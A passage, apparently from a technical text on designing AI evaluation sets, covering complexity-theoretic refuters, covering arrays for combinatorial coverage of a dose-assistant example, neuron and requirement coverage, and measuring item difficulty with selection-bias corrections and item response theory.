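There may be no efficient deterministic algorithm for the general problem. Ilango, Li and Williams showed in 2023 that if one exists, then either NP = coNP, which few researchers believe, or it is impossible to build sufficiently secure indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that two programs with the same behaviour cannot be told apart. Ren and colleagues consider very simple circuits, in which each output bit depends on only four input bits. Even for these, an efficient algorithm that works when the output is only slightly longer than the input would imply lower bounds far beyond what current techniques can prove. But a particular kind of evaluation set can still have an explicit construction, because its builder has to solve only one special case.

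With anti-checker sets, the builder may also not know which distribution to draw from. Oliveira, Pich and Santhanam (2018), in *Hardness magnification near state-of-the-art lower bounds*, study how hard it is to find these sets in the weaker sense that every small circuit gets at least one item wrong. They construct a set from the full truth table of a hard function using approximate counting, which takes most of the computation. They prove that if every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits, then circuits of almost linear size in the length of the truth table can output an anti-checker set. Most researchers expect the condition to be false. Even if it were true, the construction would need the truth table, which contains the right answer to every possible input, and an evaluator rarely has that.

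### Building items against one given system

A refuter is an efficient procedure that takes one algorithm and produces inputs that the algorithm gets wrong. This is easier than building a hitting set, because the inputs can be different for each algorithm.

Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma gave a refuter for SAT, the satisfiability problem, in 2005, on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Let $A$ be a polynomial-time algorithm that supposedly decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. An algorithm that decides SAT can also be used to find the assignment. If $A$ answers "yes" for a formula, set the first variable to true and ask again. If the answer is now "no," set it to false instead, and continue with the next variable. The search gets stuck if $A$ answers "yes" for a formula but "no" for both of the formulas obtained by fixing the next variable. These answers contradict each other, so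 at least one of the three is wrong, and nobody needs to know which formulas are really satisfiable to see this. (When no variables are left, the search evaluates the formula directly.)

For a given length $n$, the refuter works as follows:

1. Write down the statement "some formula of length $n$ is satisfiable, but the search using $A$ doesn't find a satisfying assignment for it." Anyone given the formula and an assignment could check this quickly, so the statement is in NP. The standard translation turns it into a SAT formula $\Phi_n$ of polynomial length.
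2. Ask $A$ whether $\Phi_n$ is satisfiable. If $A$ answers "no," output $\Phi_n$.
3. If $A$ answers "yes," use the search to look for a satisfying assignment of $\Phi_n$. If the search gets stuck, output the three formulas with contradictory answers.
4. If the search succeeds, the assignment describes a satisfiable formula φ on which the search fails. If $A$ answers "no" for φ, output φ. Otherwise, run the search on φ until it gets stuck and output those three formulas.

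Whenever the statement in step 1 is true, the output contains at least one formula that $A$ gets wrong. If P ≠ NP, the statement is true for infinitely many lengths, because otherwise the search, with a finite list of corrections, would solve SAT in polynomial time. The refuter works because the claim that a SAT solver fails can itself be written as a SAT formula.

Writing $\Phi_n$ requires the code of $A$. Atserias removed this requirement in 2006 with a randomized refuter that only submits inputs to the algorithm and sees its outputs, as in black-box testing. His result needs the stronger assumption that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits. Under that assumption, the refuter also works against a family of small circuits, one for each input length, even if no short program describes them all.

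Chen, Jin, Santhanam and Williams showed in 2021 that for several major conjectures, including P ≠ NP, any proof would imply that refuters exist. For many weaker impossibility results that researchers have already proved, such as limits on algorithms that read their input once using little memory, finding refuters would be a breakthrough.

They also found a task for which no refuter can exist, although no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. The task is to recognize strings that no short program can print within a certain time. To refute an algorithm that always answers "no," a procedure would have to output one of these strings. But the procedure, together with the requested length, would then be a short program that prints the string quickly. So no efficient deterministic procedure can keep producing examples of the algorithm's errors, even though it is wrong about most strings.

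### Why refuters don't carry over to language models

The most serious obstacle is that the task must be able to express the system's own failures. "There is a dose question that this assistant gets wrong" isn't itself a dose question, so the first step of the SAT procedure has no equivalent. Even if the task were SAT, the formula would be too long for the model to read. A network with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications to generate each token (a word or part of one), and each multiplication takes hundreds of logic gates, so describing how the network generates a single token would take trillions of gates.

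The theorems also concern algorithms that accept inputs of every length, and they guarantee errors at infinitely many lengths without specifying which ones. A language model has a limited input length, and all the guaranteed errors could lie beyond it. Atserias's refuter does not need the model's code but still relies on asymptotic assumptions about SAT. A mistake on a logical formula would also be weak evidence about how the model handles doses.

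The test for contradictory answers can still be useful. Suppose the assistant also answers questions about whether a patient's medicines fit into a daily schedule without harmful interactions, and the first medicine can be taken only in the morning or the evening. If the assistant says that a schedule exists, but also says that none exists with that medicine in the morning and none with it in the evening, at least one of the three answers is wrong. An evaluator can generate thousands of such sets of three questions without asking a pharmacist for any correct answers. But an assistant that always says no schedule exists never contradicts itself, so to catch it the evaluator needs at least one patient for whom they already know a schedule that works.

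## Building a set that covers combinations of conditions

Coverage is easier to build into an evaluation set than most other properties, because everything the set must include fits on a short list. In the dose example, there are 45 ways to choose two factors and 16 ways to set each pair of factors, so the list has 720 pairs of values. Each item contains 45 of these pairs, so a small set can include all 720.

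Software testers call a table of such items a covering array. Each row is a test and each column is a factor. For any $t$ columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. This property is called $t$-way coverage, and $t is the strength of the array. In the dose example, an array of strength 2 is a hitting set for 720 imaginary assistants, each of which fails exactly when one particular pair of values occurs.

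### From factors to prompts

Building the set takes five steps:

1. Choose the factors and a few values for each. This already loses some detail. If age has four bands, a fault that affects only premature babies can go unnoticed inside the band for infants.
2. State which combinations cannot occur. If one class of drug exists only as an injection, no row may combine it with a dose taken by mouth.
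3. Choose $t$. This is a guess about how many factors a fault involves, and it largely determines the size of the set.
4. Build an array that contains every allowed combination of $t$ values, and have a program check it. For ten factors, the check takes a fraction of a second.
5. Turn each row into a concrete prompt with a scoring rule.

Suppose a row combines Spanish, an infant, abbreviated phrasing, an antibiotic, a dose by mouth, impaired kidneys, millilitres, a parent asking, no other medicines and the first message of a conversation. The writer has to invent a message that fits all ten values and also gives the infant's weight and the strength of the liquid, because otherwise the question has no right answer. A pharmacist then sets the range of acceptable doses, and someone has to confirm that the finished prompt still fits all ten values.

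### How many rows are needed

The set needs at least 16 rows, because the first two factors alone have 16 pairs of values and each row contains only one of them. For ten factors, 16 rows are not enough. With 16 rows, every pair would have to appear exactly once, so every value would appear in exactly four rows of its column. Each row would then share a value with three other rows in each of the ten columns, which makes 30 matches. But there are only 15 other rows, so at least one of them would match the original row in two columns, and the pair of values they share would appear twice.

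The probabilistic method gives a number that is certainly enough. A random row contains a given pair with probability 1/16, so after $N$ random rows the expected number of missing pairs is

$$720\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^N.$$

The average number of missing pairs falls below 1 at $N = 102$. Since the number of missing pairs in any table is a whole number, some table of 102 rows must have none. A builder who draws rows at random needs 149 rows for at least a 95% chance of covering every pair.

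A little structure does much better. Suppose for now that each of the ten factors is a switch that is either on or off. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction by Kleitman and Spencer to cover every combination of any two switches in only six rows. All ten switches are on in row 1. Each switch is also on in two of the other five rows, with a different pair of rows for each switch. (Five rows contain exactly ten such pairs.) Any two switches are therefore both on in row 1. Because their pairs of rows differ, the first is on alone in at least one row, and so is the second. Their pairs occupy at most four of the five rows, so both are off in at least one row.

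To return to four values, the builder can write each value as two on/off digits. The six rows serve as one table for the first digits and again as a second table for the second digits, and combining every row of the first table with every row of the second gives 36 rows. For any two factors and any values they take, one of the six rows has the right first digits and one has the right second digits, and the array contains the combination of the two. The builder can do this by hand, and the result is within the 40-item limit in the dose assistant's specification.

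Computer search can reduce the number further. In *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) published a 24-row array for twelve factors with four values each, two rows fewer than the previous best. They found it by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a table and accepts changes for the worse less and less often as it runs. Deleting two columns leaves an array for the dose example. On average, 24 random rows would miss about 153 of the example's 720 pairs.

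The table shows how the numbers grow with $t$ for ten factors with four values each. The known arrays for $t = 3$ and $t = 4$ come from applying the two-digit construction to on/off arrays of 12 and 24 rows that Colbourn and colleagues list. Smaller arrays may exist.

| | $t = 2$ | $t = 3$ | $t = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations to cover | 720 | 7,680 | 53,760 |
| Simple lower limit on rows | 16 | 64 | 256 |
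| Rows in a known array | 24 | 144 | 576 |
| Random rows that prove existence | 102 | 569 | 2,783 |
| Random rows for a 95% chance of success | 149 | 759 | 3,549 |

Adding factors requires relatively few extra rows. For pairs, going from ten factors to 20 raises the number of rows in the existence proof from 102 to 125. Adding values or increasing the strength $t$ requires many more, because the minimum number of rows is the number of values raised to the power $t$.

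If full coverage takes too many rows, the builder can settle for rows that nearly match each combination. Colbourn and colleagues define radius-covering arrays, in which every combination of $t$ values differs from some row in at most $r$ places. For six factors with four values each, covering every combination of five values takes at least 1,024 rows. If one of the five values may differ, 64 rows are enough. This guarantee is much weaker, and it helps only if faults also appear when the conditions are slightly different.

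### Turning the existence proof into an algorithm

The proof that 102 rows are enough also gives a way to find them. Let $U$ be the number of pairs still missing. A random row contains $U/16$ of them on average, so some row contains at least that many. The method of conditional expectations finds such a row without searching through a million possibilities. Its version for covering arrays is called the density algorithm.

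The algorithm fixes the ten values of a row one at a time. For each of the four candidates for the next value, it calculates how many missing pairs the row would contain on average if all later values were random, and it picks the candidate with the highest average. The average before each choice is the mean of the four candidates' averages, so picking the highest can't lower it, and it never falls below $U/16$. After the tenth choice nothing is random, so the average is the number of missing pairs the row contains.

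Suppose the row already specifies Spanish, an infant and a parent, and the next factor is kidney function. "Impaired" would complete two missing pairs with the values already chosen. It also belongs to 12 missing pairs with values of the six factors not yet set, each with a one in four chance of being completed later, so its score is $2 + 12/4 = 5$. "Normal" would complete only one pair immediately but belongs to 20 missing pairs with later values, so its score is $1 + 20/4 = 6$, and the algorithm picks it. The algorithm can ignore missing pairs between two unset factors because they add the same amount to every candidate's score.

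Each row leaves at most 15/16 of the missing pairs uncovered, so 102 rows are again enough, but this method guarantees the result and produces the actual list. Because a row can only contain a whole number of new pairs, rounding up at every step improves the guarantee to 69 rows. The method works because a computer can list all 720 pairs and calculate exactly how likely each one is to be covered. For a hitting set against every setting of a large network, nobody can calculate how many bad networks a half-written question is likely to expose.

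Greedy tools such as IPOG build the array one factor at a time. To cover pairs, IPOG starts with the 16 combinations of the first two factors. It then adds a third column, gives each row the value that covers the most new pairs, and adds rows for any pairs still missing. It repeats this for each remaining factor. NIST offers ready-made arrays produced by a variant called IPOG-F.

An array can meet the definition and still be larger than necessary. NIST gives an example with nine rows that covers all triples of four on/off factors, although eight rows are enough. A published size is also not much use without the rows. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes how to produce the arrays for many of the smallest known sizes.

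Proving that no smaller array exists is much harder than finding a good one. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) studied three-way coverage of 17 to 20 on/off factors. Researchers had known since 1993 that 18 rows were enough, but proving that 17 were too few took almost 512 days of computation. A builder doesn't need such a proof, because anyone can check a 24-row array in moments. For the dose example, the smallest possible array has at least 17 rows, so it would save at most seven items.

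### Forbidden combinations

Constraints make the problem harder. Deleting every row that contains an impossible pair can leave possible pairs uncovered, because each deleted row also contained up to 44 other pairs. Some pairs are also impossible only because of how the rules combine. If one rule requires tablets to be taken by mouth, and another forbids giving a certain drug by mouth, that drug can't occur with tablets. A checker that doesn't infer this will count the pair as missing, even though no valid row can contain it.

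Serra and colleagues study constraints on pairs of on/off factors. Without constraints, a formula gives the smallest number of rows for any number of factors. Once some pairs are forbidden, finding the minimum is NP-hard. Constraints can lower or raise the minimum. Three unconstrained factors need four rows, but if no two of them may be off together, three rows are enough, each with a different factor off. Adding a fourth factor with no constraints raises the minimum to six, whereas four unconstrained factors need only five. Six rows are needed because each of the first three factors must be off once with the fourth on and once with the fourth off, and no two of those three can be off in the same row.

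To find the exact minimum, Serra and colleagues fix a number of rows and use integer programming, which searches for whole-number solutions to a system of inequalities. The program assigns each factor a column of ons and offs and rules out any two columns that would leave an allowed pair uncovered. If it finds an array, it tries again with one row fewer, and if it proves that none exists, it tries one row more. They also give a faster heuristic that often finds the minimum but can't prove it. Both methods apply only to factors with two values, so the dose example would need a more general tool, which may not produce the smallest array.

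### What a perfect score on the array shows

If the linking assumption holds (no fault involves more than two factors, and none is intermittent), a perfect score on all 24 items rules out every fault within the listed factors. A random set can't guarantee this, but any given two-factor fault affects at least 1 in 16 combinations, so 47 random items have at least a 95% chance of catching it. The difference of 23 items is modest when there is only one assistant to test.

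For combinations larger than its strength, the array is hardly better than a random set of the same size. Its 24 rows contain at most 2,880 of the 7,680 triples of values, so they catch at most 37.5% of the faults that depend on exactly three values. On average, 24 random rows would catch 31.5%.

Small arrays also easily miss faults that appear only some of the time. In the 24-row array, each pair occurs in one and a half items on average, so some pairs occur only once. If the assistant gets half of the questions with one of those pairs wrong, the array has a 50% chance of missing the fault. The builder can reduce this risk by requiring each pair to appear in several items. Five versions of the array, each with newly written questions, contain 120 items and include every pair at least five times. If the results on those questions are independent, the chance of missing the fault falls to about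 3%.

The share of items that the assistant fails is not normally an estimate of its failure rate, because the rows are not a random sample. If no combinations are forbidden, the builder can change this by randomly shuffling which real value each symbol stands for, separately in every column. Colbourn and colleagues note that rearranging the symbols within a column gives another valid array, and the random shuffle makes each row equally likely to be any of the 1,048,576 combinations. If the builder also draws the question for each combination at random, the share of failed items is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under a uniform distribution over combinations. But the rows still depend on one another, so the exact bounds for independent items don't apply.

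When the assistant fails an item, the builder still has to find out which of the item's 45 pairs of factor values caused the failure. One way is to write ten more versions of the item, each changing one factor. If changing a factor makes the answer correct, that factor was probably part of the cause.

### Do failures depend on only a few factors?

For ordinary software, the evidence is fairly good. Kuhn and colleagues at NIST analysed fault reports from several projects. They found that two-way testing could detect over 70% of the faults and three-way testing about 90%, according to Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. A similar study found that six-way testing could detect nearly all of the faults.

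These figures are shares of individual faults, so the chance of catching every fault in a program can be much lower. If two-way testing catches 70% of faults and a program has ten independent ones, the chance of catching all ten is about 3%. Fault reports may also underrepresent complicated faults, because a failure that needs seven conditions to coincide may never have happened.

Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it finds. This supports using coverage to choose between suites, but it doesn't show that a suite with full coverage finds every fault.

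AI systems may be different. A conventional program branches on explicit conditions, each of which usually involves only a few variables. A neural network has no such conditions, and every part of the input can affect the output.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested how models that answer questions about images handle combined changes to the image and the wording. For 1,500 questions, they altered the images in five ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast, and the wording in five ways, such as adding typing errors or changing the spacing. Each alteration had four strengths, so every question had 20 altered images, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two. They ran the originals and all the altered versions on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, which produced about 2.6 million responses.

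Qwen2.5-VL failed under at least one combination of two alterations on 28.7% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single alterations. The newer Qwen3-VL failed on 25.8%. These failures are easy to miss in an average, because fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. Testing only the 25 combinations with both alterations at maximum strength would also miss some of them. Among questions that passed all 25, Qwen2.5-VL failed under another combination on 14.1% and Qwen3-VL on 11.4%. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of matched passing tests changed to failures, so the failures were mostly not random noise.

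They then tried pairwise covering arrays with four factors, which were the kind and strength of the image alteration and the kind and strength of the wording alteration. There are five kinds of image alteration and five kinds of wording alteration, so the smallest possible array has 25 rows. The table shows how many of the affected questions various sets of 25 combinations found.

| Choice of 25 combinations | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
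|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays found more of the affected questions than random choice did, but still missed over 40% of them. How many they found also varied widely among arrays with the same proven property. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 64 arrays found between 41% and 61% of the affected questions.

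Two-factor faults can't explain most of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL. The published counts give 155 affected questions and 1,111 failures, or about seven per question. If a question failed whenever a particular value of an image factor was combined with a particular value of a wording factor, at least 16 of its 400 combinations would fail. At most 63 of the 155 questions can have that many failures. Part of the explanation is that "typing errors, strength 3" is a label for one particular altered sentence. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a stronger version may have errors in different places. The failure may depend on which word the error hits, and none of the four factors records that.

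The claim that failures depend on few factors means little until the builder has said what the factors are. If the altered image and the altered wording are the only two factors, each with 20 values, every failure in the study involves at most two factors by definition, but a pairwise array then needs all 400 combinations. In the dose example, "abbreviated phrasing" covers thousands of sentences, and the assistant may misread only some of them.

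Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) report more favourable results in *TESTIFAI*, but for average accuracy. They tested five models on tasks such as recognizing traffic signs and detecting duplicate questions. Three kinds of alteration at six levels each (including none) give 216 combinations. They ran the 91 that involve at most two alterations, trained a statistical model on the results, and used it to predict each tested model's accuracy on the other 125. The overall error was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer model runs than testing every combination. Errors were largest, at up to 10.9 percentage points, when all three alterations were at level 3 or above.

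The two studies are compatible, because average accuracy can change smoothly while the individual questions that fail are hard to predict. Tests of one or two alterations may be enough for a specification about average accuracy, but not for one that limits the failure rate to 1%, because the prediction error is several times that limit. Arif and colleagues also suggest that if each pair of alterations acts independently, all three together probably do too, but this is an assumption about realistic alterations and does not follow mathematically.

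For the dose assistant, this evidence favours three-way coverage if the service can manage 144 items, together with random items that don't depend on the choice of factors. If the service has detailed results from earlier assistants, it should also test the combinations that made them fail. That was the most effective method in Wan and Wang's comparison, but collecting a comparable history from scratch, using other models, would have taken at least 327,000 model calls.

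### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers measure coverage inside the model instead. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Finer versions divide each unit's range of activations into intervals and count how many the tests reach, or count combinations of active units. The idea comes from code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code a test suite runs. The assumption is that tests that exercise more of a model's behaviour are more likely to reveal errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such methods.

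Several studies have found little support for the idea that test sets with higher coverage expose more of a network's errors. In 2019, Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between the coverage of a set of natural inputs and the number of those inputs that the network misclassified. They suggested that earlier successes came from the search for adversarial inputs rather than from coverage. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage produced test sets that exposed fewer defects and contained less natural inputs.

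Defenders have mostly responded by changing the measure. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2023 against counting single neurons, because a network represents its inputs through the joint distribution of activations in a layer. They proposed a measure based on those distributions and reported that it correlated with the diversity of a test set. A diverse test set may still miss faults, however, and Guo and colleagues list the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

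Even a strong correlation wouldn't be a proof. A unit may be active on millions of inputs, and a single one is enough to count it as covered, so the network can still fail on the rest. Covering all pairs of factor values is certain to catch a class of faults that the builder can describe, but nobody has described a realistic class of this kind for neuron coverage. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to the network's internals, and the builder must recalculate it whenever the developers retrain the model.

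### Coverage of written requirements

Coverage can also refer to the requirements in a prompt. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of a prompt's requirements are exercised by the tests for a program that a language model wrote from that prompt. One prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$, rounds the result, converts it to binary, and returns −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. Suppose the generated program leaves out the last rule. Two ordinary tests run every line of the program and pass. A test with $n$ greater than $m$ reveals the fault, but it is redundant by the standard of code coverage because it runs no new lines.

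Tambon and colleagues use a language model to decide whether a test covers a requirement. They ask the model whether the test follows from the description, then increase its attention to one requirement. If this raises the probability of the answer "yes" by enough, they count the requirement as covered. In their experiments on two sets of programming tasks, tests generated to increase requirement coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to increase code coverage.

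The threshold and the model's judgement both affect the score, so a score of 100% doesn't prove that the tests check every requirement. If the list of requirements is short, people can match tests to requirements themselves. The dose assistant's developers could split its written policy into separate rules, such as asking for a child's weight before giving a dose, and require at least one item for each. Red-team builders do something similar with lists of harms. A reviewer could then inspect the item for each rule, but one item gives little evidence of how often the assistant breaks that rule.

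## Building a set of stated difficulty

A reviewer can verify a coverage claim by reading the list of items, but a difficulty claim also depends on who answers them. "Difficulty" can mean how often certain tested systems fail, where an item lies on a statistical scale that should also apply to future systems, or how much work a problem requires because of its mathematical structure.

### Difficulty for a panel of tested systems

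Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, define the difficulty of a set $S$ for a panel $M$ of language models as

$$\text{difficulty}(S, M) = 1 - \max_{m \in M} \text{accuracy}(m, S).$$

If the best model in the panel answers 60% of the items correctly, the set's difficulty is 0.4, and every model in the panel fails at least 40% of the items. This is the anti-checker property for a model class that contains only the panel's models.

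AutoBencher searches for difficult topics automatically:

1. One language model, the evaluator, proposes five topics. Its prompt lists the topics already tried and how accurate the answers were, and asks for topics that will produce low accuracy.
2. The program discards unimportant topics. For history, economics and science, the matching Wikipedia article must have at least 500,000 views.
3. The evaluator writes 50 questions on each remaining topic with help that the tested models don't get, such as Wikipedia articles or Python code that computes the answer.
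4. A single candidate model answers the questions, and its accuracy goes into the next prompt.
5. After eight rounds, the whole panel answers the questions on every topic. The program picks the topic with the best combined score for difficulty, for how far apart the models' accuracies are, and for how poorly older benchmarks predict their ranking. The evaluator then writes a new, larger set on that topic.

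A run of AutoBencher costs about $15. For history questions, the best model's error rate was 10% on human-written benchmarks and 44% on AutoBencher's. For economics questions, the rates were 6% and 32%. Li and colleagues report that difficulty rose by 22% on average and that it rose in every domain, but in their published table the difficulty of the multilingual questions falls from 0.606 to 0.113.

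Automatic search still requires human judgement. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that agents can build benchmarks entirely on their own, but that current models nearly saturate them. The agents made the benchmarks hard enough only when people gave specific directions about what to build and how.

### Failed items look harder than they are

Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 dose questions correctly. A builder runs it once and keeps the 500 or so questions it got wrong. The set looks impossible because its recorded pass rate is zero. But on a second run the assistant passes about 250 of the 500, because those questions were no harder than the rest. Stricter filtering doesn't help. If the builder keeps only the questions that the assistant fails five times in a row, about 31 remain, and the assistant still passes about half of them on the sixth run.

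Real sets also contain items that a system always passes or always fails, which makes the bias smaller. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. The agent passed 77 tasks every time and failed 28 every time, so only the other 45 could cause this bias. It passed 68% of all runs, so a single run would fail about 48 tasks, and a second run would pass at most about 11 of those. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 long tasks five times with each of five agents. Of the original results, 74 were failures, and for 21 of those, the five reruns didn't all receive the same grade (pass, partial or fail).

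Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, used model failures to select expert questions. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the leading models and went on to human review. The final set has 2,500 questions. The models in their first results still scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, which Phan and colleagues attribute to noise in the models' answers. Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong answer keys. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected questions with faulty wording or answers, model accuracy on them rose by 30 to 40 percentage points.

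The same bias affects the choice of a topic. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on each of 40 topics, and a builder tests it on 50 questions per topic. By chance, the lowest measured accuracy will be around 56%. On new questions about that topic, the model's accuracy will be back around 70%. AutoBencher guards against this in its final step by writing new questions after it has chosen the topic.

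*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) gives data on the size of the effect. Its system, BeTaL, adjusts the settings of a problem generator to bring a target model's pass rate close to a chosen value, such as 25% or 75%. Over ten rounds, a language model proposes settings and revises them using the measured pass rate. BeTaL then generates a larger set from the settings that came closest to the target. Across three kinds of task and three proposing models, the pass rate was further from the target on the new set in eight of nine cases. With GPT-5 proposing settings for spatial puzzles, the gap grew from 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies a similar choice, in which a model writes four versions of a prompt and keeps the one that scores best. The gain shrank on held-out questions by about as much as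 sampling noise predicts.

The solution is to finish choosing the items, then measure difficulty on fresh runs. This is still necessary at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling of the model's words. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that agents' scores still varied between runs at that setting, with a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points.

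Fresh runs can prove a statement about named systems. Suppose the specification requires each of ten assistants to fail at least 30% of a fixed set of 500 items on average. To keep the total error probability at 5%, the builder allows 0.5% for each assistant. With one fresh run per item, Hoeffding's inequality establishes the requirement for an assistant that fails at least about 37.3% of its runs. With four runs per item, the threshold drops to about 33.6%. The results must be independent, but the items don't have to be a random sample because the statement concerns only these 500.

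The result doesn't extend to other assistants, and it may not even allow a fair comparison among the ten. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered datasets by removing what one model could answer. Models built on the same pretrained model as the filter never rose in the ranking and sometimes fell. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that filtering can also remove a skill the task requires if the filtering model has already mastered it. If today's assistants handle adult tablet doses well, a filtered set may contain no questions about them, and it then won't detect a later assistant that gets them wrong.

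### One scale for items and systems

Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of respondents together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each system an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$, and assumes that

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A system has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals its ability. For a system of ability 0 to pass items 30% of the time, the formula gives a difficulty of $b = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. A system of ability 1 would pass the same items about 54% of the time. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves these pass rates unchanged, so the builder has to fix the zero point, for example by setting the average ability of a reference panel to 0.

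The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply an item separates weaker systems from stronger ones:

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

With $a = 2$, a 30% pass rate at ability 0 requires a difficulty of only 0.42, and a system of ability 1 passes 76% of the time.

Once a panel's abilities are known, the builder can place a new item on the scale without repeating the whole analysis. In the Rasch model, the most likely difficulty $b$ is the one for which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number. Suppose systems with abilities −1, 0 and 1 each try an item ten times and give 10 correct answers in total. The estimate is then $b \approx 0.80$. If none of the 30 answers is correct, the estimate is infinite, so the data show that the item is hard for the panel but not how hard. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for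 Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) notes that extremely difficult items and items whose answers have leaked into training data are both common in language model evaluation.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used the Rasch model to estimate item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. They rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and looked for gaps. In eight benchmarks, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale. One of these was HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, whose largest gap covered 16.5%. They also proved that if a model improves only at difficulties inside a gap, no number of repeated runs is sure to reveal the improvement.

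They also prove a bound on how much the mix of difficulties can distort a comparison. Let $\Delta(z)$ be the difference between two models' pass rates at difficulty $z$, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of difficulty. The difference between their benchmark scores is then within $L \times W$ of the difference under a target mix of difficulties, where $W$ is the average distance the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target. For MATH-500, a set of competition problems, $W$ is 0.164 when the target is an even spread. With $L = 1$, the measured gap between two models could be off by up to about 16 percentage points.

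To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, in which a language model rewrites existing items to reach a target difficulty. A panel of models attempts each new version, and the versions closest to the target are rewritten in the next round. On eight benchmarks, the selected items were on average within 0.005 of the target on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.048 for a simpler search with the same budget. Part of this precision is probably selection bias, because BenchFill uses noisy estimates to pick the best of up to 128 versions. People reviewed the finished items.

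### Choosing items with an integer program

A very hard set measures ability poorly, since a system that fails almost everything gives little information about how close it came to passing. The Fisher information of an item at ability $\theta$ is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(\theta)\,(1-P(\theta)),$$

where $P(\theta)$ is the chance of passing. The information of a whole test is the sum over its items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is about $1/\sqrt{\text{total information}}$. In the Rasch model, 40 items with a 50% pass rate provide 10 units of information and a standard error of 0.32. With a 30% pass rate the standard error is 0.35, only slightly worse. With a 5% pass rate it is 0.73, and matching the first test would take about 210 items.

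If the builder has a bank of items with known parameters, choosing the best 40 is an integer program. Let $x_i$ be 1 if item $i$ is in the set and 0 if it isn't. For a target pass rate of 30% at ability 0, the program is

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i I_i(0)\,x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = 40, \quad 11.5 \le \sum_i P_i(0)\,x_i \le 12.5.$$

The builder calculates every $I_i(0)$ and $P_i(0)$ in advance, so all the formulas are linear in the unknowns. The builder can add constraints that require at least five items for each age band, forbid two near-duplicates in the same set, or require each of the 720 pairs of factor values to appear at least once. A solver that runs to completion either returns the best possible set or proves that the bank contains no set that meets the constraints. Wim van der Linden's *Linear Models for Optimal Test Design* (2005) develops this method, known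 as automated test assembly, in detail.

The proof depends on the accuracy of the item parameters. Because the program selects for high information, it tends to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated in calibration. This is selection bias again, and the builder should correct it the same way, by re-estimating the chosen items' parameters from fresh runs, preferably with systems that weren't in the original panel.

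### Whether the scale holds for new systems

The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Application* recommends writing difficulty targets into a test's specification and reusing a calibrated bank of items to score new models. Reusing the bank relies on the linking assumption that an item's parameters stay the same for models outside the calibration panel.

School tests can be calibrated on thousands of students, but AI evaluators often have small panels, perhaps only tens or hundreds of distinct models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the resulting parameters can be much less precise. With 12 models and one answer from each, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty is at least 0.58. For an item with an estimated difficulty of 0.85, a 95% interval for the pass rate at ability 0 runs from about 12% to 57%. Sun and colleagues ran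 their 12 models up to 32 times per item, which greatly reduces the noise in each model's pass rate. But the panel still has only 12 models, and different items may be hard for a new one.

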